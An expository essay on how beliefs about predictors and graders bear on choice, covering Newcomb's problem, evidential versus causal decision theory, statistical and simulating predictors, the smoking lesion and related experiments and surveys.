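# Acting as Though a Predictor or Grader Is Watching: Beliefs about Observers in Decision Theory

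## Predictors, graders and the two standard rules of choice

Decision theory studies how a reasoner ought to choose, given her beliefs and aims. In many textbook cases, she faces chance events that she can't influence. Her decision to carry an umbrella, for example, doesn't affect whether it rains. In other cases, something responds to what she does or to what it expects her to do, and believing this may change what she chooses.

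When a passenger boards a regional bus in Switzerland, nobody checks her ticket at the door. Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber (2026) explain in *Visible or Covert?* that inspectors instead make random spot checks, some in uniform and some in plain clothes, and that a first offence costs CHF 100. The passenger has to decide whether to buy a ticket without knowing whether anyone will inspect her before her stop.

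Suppose a person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she started thinking about the choice, a predictor that is very good at forecasting such choices predicted hers. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take that box alone, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both.

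The inspector and the forecaster are both observers. Here, an observer is anything whose response depends on what the reasoner does or on what it expects the reasoner to do. It need not be a person or even conscious, so a ticket barrier is an observer too. A grader is an observer that judges the choice after the reasoner has made it, then rewards or penalizes it. A predictor is an observer that forecasts the choice and acts on that forecast before the reasoner chooses.

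The difference in timing matters because it affects what the choice can cause. Riding without a ticket causes the fine, but taking both boxes does not cause the opaque box to be empty, because the box was already empty or full when the chooser reached for it. If her choice matches the forecast, that is because both depend on earlier facts about her, such as her habits, her history and the state of her brain.

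A grader can still do some of its work in advance. Correa, Harks and colleagues (2014), in *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks*, model a transit operator that first sets the probability of an inspection on each stretch of the network. Passengers then respond by weighing the price of a ticket against the expected fine. The inspector is still a grader, because passengers are fined only after they have travelled without a ticket. One organisation can also be both predictor and grader, as when an operator predicts which lines will have evasion and sends inspectors there to check tickets.

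Some evidence suggests that passengers' beliefs about inspectors affect their behaviour. Wallimann and colleagues analysed 178,686 inspection records from PostAuto, the largest regional bus operator in Switzerland. They estimated that inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than inspectors in plain clothes, a drop of about 26% relative to the average. They suggest that some passengers may comply when they see the uniform. The records come from ordinary operations, not an experiment, so the estimate assumes that the choice of clothing was as good as random among comparable lines. Passengers who avoid a visible inspector would also lower the count.

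### Newcomb's problem

The two boxes are known as Newcomb's problem, after the physicist William Newcomb, who invented it. The philosopher Robert Nozick put it into print in 1969. Taking only the opaque box is one-boxing; taking both is two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the payoffs like this:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
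|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick put no figure on the predictor's reliability. He only asked his readers to imagine having enormous confidence in it. Later writers usually want a number, and the statistician Radford Neal is careful about which number. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defines the accuracy R as the probability that the predictor is right given the act, and he assumes the same R for people who take one box and people who take two:

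P(predicted one box | takes one box) = P(predicted two boxes | takes two boxes) = R

The phrase "given the act" rules out predictors that are accurate only because most people choose the same way. Suppose that 95 people in every 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing every time without looking at anybody. It is right 95% of the time, but its forecasts don't help tell one person's choice from another's, and the five people who take one box get nothing. Neal measures accuracy separately for each act, so this predictor has an accuracy of 1 for two-boxers and 0 for one-boxers, and it fails the condition.

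Neal's other conditions rule out ways of making the problem easier. The predictor fills the boxes before the chooser begins to deliberate, and nobody can alter them afterwards. Otherwise her thinking might influence the forecast, and the choice would look more like an ordinary case of cause and effect. She has plenty of time to think and is free to change her mind. She knows R, and nothing else she knows should change her estimate of it, including her headache, her first inclination to take one box, or her dislike of a decision theory course she once took. She cares only about the money and plays only once, so she has no reputation to build for a later round.

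### Credence, expected utility and dominance

A credence is a reasoner's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A passenger with a credence of 0.1 that inspectors will board thinks there is a one in ten chance that they will. Utility is a number that measures how much the reasoner values an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, utility is stipulated to rise in proportion to the dollars received. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

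There appears to be a shortcut that needs no probabilities at all. One act dominates another if it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and it seems obvious that nobody should choose a dominated act. But the shortcut can go badly wrong. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam, with these utilities:

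| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns. If she is going to pass anyway, she may as well have fun, and if she is going to fail anyway, likewise. The mistake is that "will pass" is not a fixed fact sitting there while she makes up her mind. Schwarz gives her a credence of 0.9 that she will pass if she studies and 0.2 that she will pass if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study. (Her examiner, incidentally, is a grader.)

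So dominance is a safe guide only when the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" has two relevant meanings. A state is causally independent of an act if the act does not influence it. It is probabilistically independent if learning that the reasoner had performed the act would leave one's credence in the state unchanged. Passing the exam is not independent of the student's act in either sense, so dominance is not a safe guide for the student under either meaning.

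In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it, since learning that someone took one box is strong evidence that the box was full. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the payoff table, so the dominance argument for two-boxing works if the independence it requires is causal. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem objected that the argument assumes a probabilistic independence that the story rules out. A defender of two-boxing can reply that the argument needs only causal independence. The two standard rules of choice differ on which kind of independence should matter to a chooser.

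### The two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best outcome. In words: for each state of the world, take the probability of that state given that the reasoner performs the act, multiply it by the utility of performing the act in that state, and add up the results. In symbols, for an act A and states S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

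P(Sᵢ | A) is the ordinary conditional probability P(Sᵢ & A) / P(A). Schwarz works through Newcomb's problem for someone who is 95% confident in the predictor. One-boxing comes to 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000 and two-boxing comes to 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so under EDT she takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that causes the best expected outcome. The sum has the same shape, but each state now gets the probability that it would obtain if the reasoner performed the act, with only the act's causal effects counted. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this in 1972, in a letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version in 1978. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A > Sᵢ stands for "if A were performed, Sᵢ would obtain", and the rule becomes:

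EU(A) = Σ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The person facing the boxes can't affect what is inside them by choosing, so under CDT her credence that the million is there, q, is the same in both calculations. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every value of q, so she takes both boxes and doesn't need to know how good the predictor is.

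Lewis reached the same verdict by a slightly different route. He argued in *Causal decision theory* (1981) that the older, noncausal theory, though simpler, sometimes gives wrong answers. His version builds causation into the states themselves. Each state is a complete hypothesis, Kᵢ, about how the things the reasoner cares about do and do not depend causally on her act, and the formula weights these by her plain credence in them:

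EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

In Newcomb's problem, the two such hypotheses that matter are that the box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under either hypothesis.

Gibbard and Harper described the difference as one between an act's value as news and its efficacy in reaching the reasoner's goals. One-boxing would be good news because it indicates that the million is in the box, but it would do nothing to put the money there. After more than fifty years of argument, philosophers still disagree about which of the two should guide a choice.

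EDT and CDT give the same answer in the bus example. Suppose the passenger has a credence of 0.1 that inspectors will check her. Her probability of a fine given that she rides without a ticket is 0.1, and so is her probability that riding without a ticket would bring a fine. With a ticket, both are zero, so the two theories make the same calculation. Separating them takes a more contrived case. For example, she might be tempted to skip the fare mainly on quiet evenings, when fewer inspectors are about, so that her temptation is a sign that she is less likely to be checked. Even then, the two probabilities are equal again once she takes into account that it is a quiet evening.

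The act typically causes a grader's response, so a reasoner who believes in a grader has a reason to take it into account under both EDT and CDT. A predictor that has already acted gives her such a reason under EDT, but not under CDT unless she is wrong about something in her situation.

### Which one am I?

She might also be wrong about who she is. Most credences are about what the world is like, but a self-locating credence is about which of several similar individuals one is, or which of several similar moments is the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher John Perry. An amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however many facts he learns, he still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is in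 aisle five on the sixth floor. Anthropic reasoning, which is unrelated to the AI company Anthropic, is the attempt to draw conclusions from the fact that one finds oneself in a certain position. Bostrom, in *The Epistemological Mystique of Self-Locating Belief*, asks what a person can infer from her own location and how she should divide her credence when she is unsure which location is hers. He finds that each of the three models he explores leads to paradox. Self-locating credences matter for predictors because some predictors might work by running a copy of the chooser. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, points out that she may then be unable to tell whether she is the original or the copy.

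### Three questions about a supposed observer

It is easy to imagine an observer, and the formulas above will accept any probabilities a reasoner cares to feed them. Before she changes her behaviour for the sake of one, she can ask three things about it:

1. Does it exist?
2. Does its response track what she does?
3. Does that response affect anything she values?

The bus passenger has good grounds for believing that ticket inspectors exist. According to Wallimann and colleagues, public transport operators in Switzerland caught 1,173,295 passengers without a fully valid ticket in 2025. But she has only a credence that an inspector is on this bus tonight. The person in front of the boxes can take the predictor's existence as given, which nobody can do outside a thought experiment.

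Tracking can fail even when the observer is real. An inspector who fined every passenger, with or without a ticket, would give nobody a reason to pay the fare. The predictor that always forecasts two-boxing fails in the same way. Tracking does not have to be causal, though. A fine tracks the act because the act causes it, while a good forecast tracks the act because both depend on what the chooser was already like. EDT and CDT differ on whether noncausal tracking gives the chooser any reason to act.

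Stipulating that a predictor tracks someone's choice is also much easier than explaining how it could. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged those who take Newcomb's problem seriously to describe a case in full and say how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal quotes the challenge and sets out to meet it. The same demand is fair for any supposed observer. A bus passenger can point to posted penalties and to people she has seen fined, but someone who merely feels that her choices are being anticipated has no comparable evidence.

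A belief in an observer is well founded when the evidence supports both that the observer exists and that its response tracks what the reasoner does. Such a belief may still make no difference to what the reasoner should do. For example, she could ignore a highly accurate predictor that did nothing with its forecast except write it in a notebook.

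## Predictors that rely on statistics

Groups of people differ on average in nearly everything, from how often they go to the cinema to how well they play backgammon. Neal argues that it would be a coincidence if they did not also differ in how they choose in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could use these differences without simulating anyone's thoughts. It would sort each person into a category by observable traits, such as place of birth, education, height or brain volume, and predict her choice from what others in that category had chosen. Some of these traits might have little to do with why she chooses as she does. Height, for example, could help only because it correlates with sex.

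The obvious method is to forecast whichever choice is more common in the person's category. This works, but not equally well for everyone. Take one of Neal's examples and suppose that 1,000 people take part:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (800 people) | 40 | 760 |
| Group B (200 people) | 110 | 90 |

The predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone in group A and one-boxing for everyone in group B. It correctly forecasts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). But R has to be the same for both, so the predictor also forecasts one-boxing for a randomly chosen 13.9% of group A. Its forecasts are then correct for 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers.

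Getting the figures for the table is harder. The predictor can't just ask people what they would do, because their answers often differ from what they do when the money is real. It therefore has to put a sample of people into what they believe is a real Newcomb's problem, before it has the data to run one. Neal suggests that it could fake a track record, perhaps by bribing people to say they had already taken part. It would then check whether the choices it observed would let it predict as accurately as it had claimed. If not, it would claim a lower accuracy to a new sample and try again. Once the claimed and achievable accuracies match, it can make real forecasts, and later participants can rely on a genuine record. Neal admits that this would take money and "flexible ethical principles", and that the two accuracies might never match at a useful level, though he thinks this unlikely.

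### The break-even accuracy

For someone who follows EDT, 77% is far more than enough. With accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when:

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000

R > 0.5005

When the predictor's accuracy, R, is 0.5005, one-boxing and two-boxing are both worth $500,500. Above that threshold, one-boxing is worth more. A predictor can therefore favor one-boxing while barely beating a coin toss, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times bigger than the other prize. If it were only ten times bigger, the threshold would rise to 0.55. At R = 0.77, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

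CDT has no such threshold, because the chooser uses the same credence that the million is there, q, for both acts. The predictor's accuracy can still affect q. Suppose R is 0.9 and she is nearly sure she will take one box. Her q should then be close to 0.9, so she values one-boxing at about $900,000 and two-boxing at about $901,000. If she is nearly sure she will take both, q is close to 0.1 and the values are about $100,000 and $101,000. Changing the accuracy changes both values by the same amount, so two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, and a causalist (someone who follows CDT) takes both boxes at R = 0.51 and also at R = 0.9999.

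Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy was 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would still take one box. An evidentialist (someone who follows EDT) should, because at 0.6 her expected payoff is $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both. A reader who would take one box at 0.99 but both at 0.6 is not choosing by EDT's expected payoffs alone.

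### What the chooser must not know

The chooser has to believe that the predictor's accuracy applies to her, whichever act she chooses, and not just to the population as a whole. Neal spends much of his paper working out when she should believe this.

He begins with a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger in which this condition fails. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant just one question, which is whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000. The story seems to make fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have worked out that the box was empty. She knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that the oracle knew nothing else about her. Her own choice gave her no further evidence, so she should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. (Supporters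 of functional decision theory, a rival to both, would one-box even when they could see into both boxes.)

More generally, if she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, her credence that the box is full is fixed before she chooses. She faces a genuine Newcomb's problem only if she lacks some of this information. If her category depends on a gene variant or her brain volume, she probably doesn't know which category she is in, and she should trust the predictor to exactly degree R. The same is true if she knows her category but nothing that distinguishes it from the others.

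In intermediate cases, the figure varies. Neal gives an example with R = 0.7 in which one group makes up 80% of the population and the other 20%. Someone who has no idea how either group tends to choose should put the predictor's chance of being right about her at 0.72 if she is in the large group and 0.63 if she is in the small one. Both are well above 0.5005. But if she starts with strong beliefs about how people in each group choose, her estimate for one of the two acts can be as low as 0.287.

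Real people also know a great deal about themselves that no predictor of this kind could know. A chooser might have had an unusual religious upbringing. She might have just thought of what seems to her a very original argument for taking both boxes, and conclude that the predictor can't have seen it coming. Neal suggests keeping the categories secret, or making them so narrow that her oddities are common within her own category. This would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that she sees herself as typical, and Neal says that whether anyone could run a valid case in practice is an empirical question. His argument only needs a case that is easy to imagine without demons or future technology. Such a case answers Bermúdez's challenge, at least for moderate accuracy. (He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the chooser's thoughts.)

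### The smoking lesion

Neal thinks the chooser should take both boxes when the predictor works this way. To persuade people who disagree, he starts with a medical example on which nearly everyone agrees. Susan would enjoy smoking, and she believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, says Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who thinks otherwise.

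At first sight, this is a problem for EDT. Smoking would be evidence that Susan has the lesion, and she cares much more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Under EDT, it seems she should abstain, even though abstaining would not improve her health.

Evidentialists usually reply with the "tickle" defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, then Susan can notice her own desire to smoke, which is the tickle. The desire is the bad news. Once she has taken it into account, her credence that she has the lesion is the same whether she smokes or not:

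P(lesion | desire & smokes) = P(lesion | desire & abstains)

In the smoking lesion problem, if the lesion influences an evidentialist's choice only through an urge she has already noticed, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so she may as well smoke. The same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relied entirely on something she could notice in herself, such as her first inclination. But then she would know too much for it to be a genuine Newcomb's problem.

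Neal suspects that the defence is too clever to explain why people think Susan should smoke, and he describes a version in which it isn't available. In this version, everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts. The lesion affects how people reason about decisions, so people with it tend to follow a rule like CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to follow a rule that leads them to abstain. Susan's desire to smoke is therefore no evidence that she has the lesion, and the first sign of it is her decision.

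Two philosophers had already argued that the lesion couldn't cause smoking by affecting which decision rule people use. Ellery Eells assumed that rational people would all use the same correct rule. Neal replies that people have been making mistakes about Newcomb's problem for decades despite careful thought. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT recommend the same choice to those people, so the lesion couldn't be working through their choice of rule. Neal responds by stipulating that everyone has heard of the correlation.

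These replies are good enough to defend the example, but not everyone has to agree about it any more. An evidentialist can say that Susan may smoke in the original story, because of the tickle, but should abstain in the new one. Neal asks how an evidentialist who says this would explain away the intuition that Susan should smoke in the original. If the tickle defence works, the evidentialist doesn't need to explain it away.

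### One forecast for everybody

Neal's next example is an "impersonal" Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for a whole population. The participants know that either 80% or 20% of people like them take one box, but they don't know which. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority and leaves every opaque box empty if they are the minority.

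A participant who thinks she is typical, and who gives the two possibilities equal credence, can treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If she takes both boxes, she should be 80% confident that two-boxers are the majority. For an evidentialist, the expected payoffs are the same as with an individual predictor with R = 0.8, which are $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both.

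But within the population, either everyone's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so the two-boxers, who expected to be poor, always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. This seems to be Neal's most effective example, because EDT favours an act that leaves everyone who does it worse off than everyone around them who doesn't. An evidentialist can reply by comparing people across many populations. If one-boxing and two-boxing towns are equally common and equally large, 80% of all one-boxers live in towns where the boxes are full, and one-boxers are much richer on average. A causalist would say that they are richer because of where they live.

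Neal then returns to individual forecasts with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Most of the Italians are Catholic and eat spaghetti, and they have all read *The Divine Comedy*. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*. The predictor achieves R = 0.8, but the residents don't know how. It might be using church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores.

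As a resident reaches for both boxes, she should be 80% confident that the opaque one is empty. Neal thinks that if she knew all the causes connecting her choice with the forecast, it would be clear that she should take both. He thinks this is true whatever the causes are, so she should also take both when she doesn't know them. The smoking example has only two possibilities to picture, but this one has an enormous number, and Neal suggests that this is why people lose track of the causal reasoning. An evidentialist will reject the step from "best whatever the causes are" to "best when I don't know the causes".

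### Paying to find out

The philosopher John Pollock tested that step with an example. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene with a one-box variant and a two-box variant. The chooser can take a genetic test that reveals her variant, and so what is in the opaque box. The test is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Pollock claims that once she knows the result, she should obviously take both boxes. Since she would take both whatever the result was, he concludes that she should take both without the test and save the $500.

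An evidentialist may want to buy the test. Suppose that R is 0.8 and that she is settled on taking one box, so she expects $800,000. After the forecast, she gets the chance to take the test by luck, and suppose that her taking it isn't evidence about which variant she has. Once she has the result, her choice will give her no further evidence about the box, so she can take the extra $1,000 too. She then expects $800,500 after paying for the test. Neal makes the same point about his version of the smoking example. It seems that an evidentialist should pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. He thinks this is clearly irrational.

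In a reply that Neal quotes, Ahmed says that the chooser faces different problems before and after she gets the information. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she gets it, so a different act can be rational afterwards. Anyone who insists that this change doesn't matter unless she has also learned something about what her act causes would be assuming from the start that EDT is wrong.

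Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument needs a premise that an evidentialist would deny. It still seems odd for her to pay $500 for an answer when either answer would lead her to do something she could have done for free.

Pollock also claimed that if the two variants were equally common, a rational person who took both boxes would receive $501,000 on average. Neal agrees with Pollock about what to choose but rejects this claim. If rational two-boxers did that well, the predictor would not be accurate about them, and the case would not be a Newcomb problem. In a genuine Newcomb problem, a two-boxer has to accept that she will probably receive $1,000.

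### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked their opponents, "If taking both boxes is so smart, why ain'cha rich?" At R = 0.8, one-boxers leave with $800,000 on average and two-boxers with $201,000, a difference everyone could predict in advance. Two-boxers answer that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They add that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would want the chooser to take both, whatever it contained.

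Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, turned the dispute into a one-act play. Professor Causey, a causalist, works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches, predicts whether that person will touch it, and then selects one of two programs:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Regular shock | Pleasant melody |
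| Don't touch | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better in both columns, so Causey puts his finger in every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time. The students mostly leave the outlets alone and never get a shock. Nobody has ever heard the melody.

Elga lists several replies that a causalist could make. By the time Causey reached an outlet, the outlet had already selected the program with the shocks, so his only options were a regular shock and a worse one, and he need not be embarrassed about choosing the milder one. The same reply works for the boxes, since a typical two-boxer was choosing between $1,000 and nothing because the million was never there. Causalists can also agree that anyone who expects to meet a lot of these outlets should try to become the kind of person who doesn't touch them, but they treat that as a separate question from what to do at a particular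 outlet. The first reply fails on a different account, proposed by Ahmed, of which outcomes are available to a person.

The play then makes EDT look just as bad. Professor Evidentia wants to minimise the number of shocks that her visitor, Ms Neutra, receives, so she gets out a stun gun to shock her. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia reasons that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra remembers what happened last week and offers to tell her. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because either answer would convince her that firing was pointless. She would then not fire, and the device would have predicted this and given Neutra the twenty shocks.

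An evidentialist could therefore pay for information about Pollock's gene but refuse free information about last week's shocks. The gene test came about by luck and played no part in the forecast, whereas Evidentia expects the device to have taken into account whether she would listen.

Elga thinks that the two professors face the same problem and that the cases differ only in superficial details. Many decision theorists hold views on which Causey is rational, and many hold views on which Evidentia is, but almost none hold a view on which both are irrational. He conjectures that the superficial details mislead readers in at least one of the cases. For example, a reader might suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary ones, and anyone who took that suspicion seriously enough should leave them alone under both EDT and CDT. Elga concludes that each side needs to give a good argument for its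 own answer and explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

### How people choose

Causalists can find such an explanation in *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky 1992). Much of its evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or compete. Each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both compete. Many subjects competed when they knew their opponent's choice, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, according to which someone who prefers an option in every possible state of the world should also prefer it when she doesn't know which state she is in.

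After several dozen of these questions, the experimenters gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem, which Neal describes in detail. They told the participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their next choice. Box A contained 20 points, and box B contained either 250 points or nothing. The experimenters said that 92% of the people who had taken only box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes. Each participant told the person in charge what she preferred before learning what was in box B. Of the 40, 65% chose box B alone and 35% chose both.

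Shafir and Tversky called the reasoning behind such choices quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as though their choice could influence something already settled, even though they don't really believe it could. Neal thinks this explains much of the appeal of one-boxing, because the causes behind a realistic forecast are so uncertain.

But the experiment doesn't show that the one-boxers were confused. An evidentialist given the same figures would value box B alone at 230 points and both boxes at 62.5, so she would also have taken only box B. She might also behave like the subjects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If she thinks her opponent is similar to her, her own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too, until she learns what the opponent did. The results show that uncertainty can change what people choose, but Pollock and Ahmed disagree about whether it should.

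The test was also some way from a genuine Newcomb's problem, as Neal points out. There was no program, the stakes were around a dollar, and the participants answered all the questions in about 40 minutes, so they can't have deliberated for long. The experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so these figures are probably too high. Still, they are a hint from real choices that a statistical predictor's accuracy could exceed 0.5005.

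Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 31% gave another answer. Another 714 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, though there were only 48 of them. Decision theorists have thought about the problem most, but their preference for two-boxing may partly reflect whom the field attracts and how it trains them.

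The two sides should agree about the odds. Suppose that a causalist and an evidentialist both live in the town of Norwegians and Italians and have good evidence that R is 0.8. If they see a neighbour reach for both boxes, each should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the opaque box is empty. The causalist should accept the same odds about her own box as she reaches for both. The two have the same evidence about what is in the boxes, but they disagree about whether it is a reason to leave $1,000 behind. A longer record of successful forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement.

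## Predictors that simulate the person choosing

A predictor that relies on statistics can improve its forecasts by combining more traits, but only up to a point. If it measures the strength of every connection between the cells in someone's brain, nobody else in its records will match her. Neal argues that it could then use those measurements only if it knew how brains work. He thinks that to be right 99.99% of the time, it would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room around her. A cruder method would miss things that can tip a close decision, such as an old memory that surfaces or a pencil lead that snaps during a calculation.

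A predictor that worked this way would give the chooser a new reason to take one box, and this time the reason is causal. The argument has five premises:

1. A near-perfect predictor has to run a detailed simulation of the chooser.
2. The simulation is conscious, and nothing in its experience reveals that it is a simulation.
3. So the person deliberating in front of the boxes can't be sure that she isn't the simulation.
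4. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty.
5. Whichever of the two she is, she wants the real person to get the money.

If all five are true, CDT can recommend one-boxing without backward causation. The predictor examines the real person, runs the simulation faster than real life, sees what the simulated person chooses and fills the boxes accordingly. Only then does the real person start to deliberate. (Neal mentions that if the computer were too slow, the predictor could slow down time for the real person by putting her in a strong gravitational field, but he calls this utterly impractical.) The chooser doesn't know whether she is making the simulated choice, which causes the filling in the ordinary way, or the real one, which affects only which boxes she takes home.

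### How the argument developed

David Lewis came close to this argument in 1979. In a passage that Neal quotes, he wrote that "the potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation", and imagined an atom-by-atom replica of himself facing a replica of his predicament. He didn't ask how he could know that he wasn't the replica. Neal finds it strange that the idea of a simulating predictor appeared several times in the literature before anyone drew this conclusion.

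Neal had drawn this conclusion in the 1980s, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He published it two decades later in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006), where he used it to warn against fantastic assumptions in thought experiments. He complained that people accept a predictor far beyond present technology and then reason as if everything else about the chooser's situation were normal. He would have found the case for two-boxing convincing if he hadn't asked how the predictor made its predictions.

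Neal also reconsidered the friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to take both. If she is the simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, Neal thinks he will advise her to take one box. This is plausible because a simulation of the room might have to include the friend, who would then also be unsure whether he was simulated.

Aaronson arrived at the idea independently and published it on his blog in 2005. He supports the first premise by arguing that a chooser can base her decision on anything she likes. He imagines someone whose mind wanders from the predictor to a summer camp counsellor, and then to the candy bars she once hid. She counts the letters in three of the names and phrases that came to mind, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To forecast this, the predictor would need to have her memories and know which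 ones would come up. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", adapting a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. He means that anyone who can reliably predict how many boxes she takes can also predict everything else about her.

In the blog post, Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so an accurate predictor contains a copy of the chooser by definition. His later version, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), relies less on this definition. He observes that there seems to be no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone and a second copy of her. He pictures the real and simulated choosers as two entities, separated in space and time, that are "tethered together" and share the same interests. He calls this the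 only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

The argument doesn't require a new decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) contrasts it with theories on which a single decision influences both the prediction and the physical act. In the simulation argument, the chooser influences only one of the two and is uncertain which.

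### Neal's calculation

In his 2026 paper, Neal works out the payoffs. There are four possible states, depending on whether the chooser is real or simulated and on what the other version of her does. Each entry is the amount that the real person receives:

| | She is real; the simulation takes one | She is real; the simulation takes both | She is simulated; the real person takes one | She is simulated; the real person takes both |
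|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 in the two states in which she is real, and worse by $1,000,000 in the two in which she is simulated. Neal assumes that nothing she knows bears on which of the two she is, and so gives her a credence of 1/2 in each. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is:

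½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = $499,500

For EDT, she also has to treat her choice as evidence about the other version of her. Neal assumes that the two make the same choice with probability R, whichever of them she is. The expected values are:

One box: (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000

Both boxes: ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000 + (R/2) × 1,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000

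Subtracting the second from the first leaves $999,000 × R. This is positive for any R above zero, so she takes one box under EDT as well.

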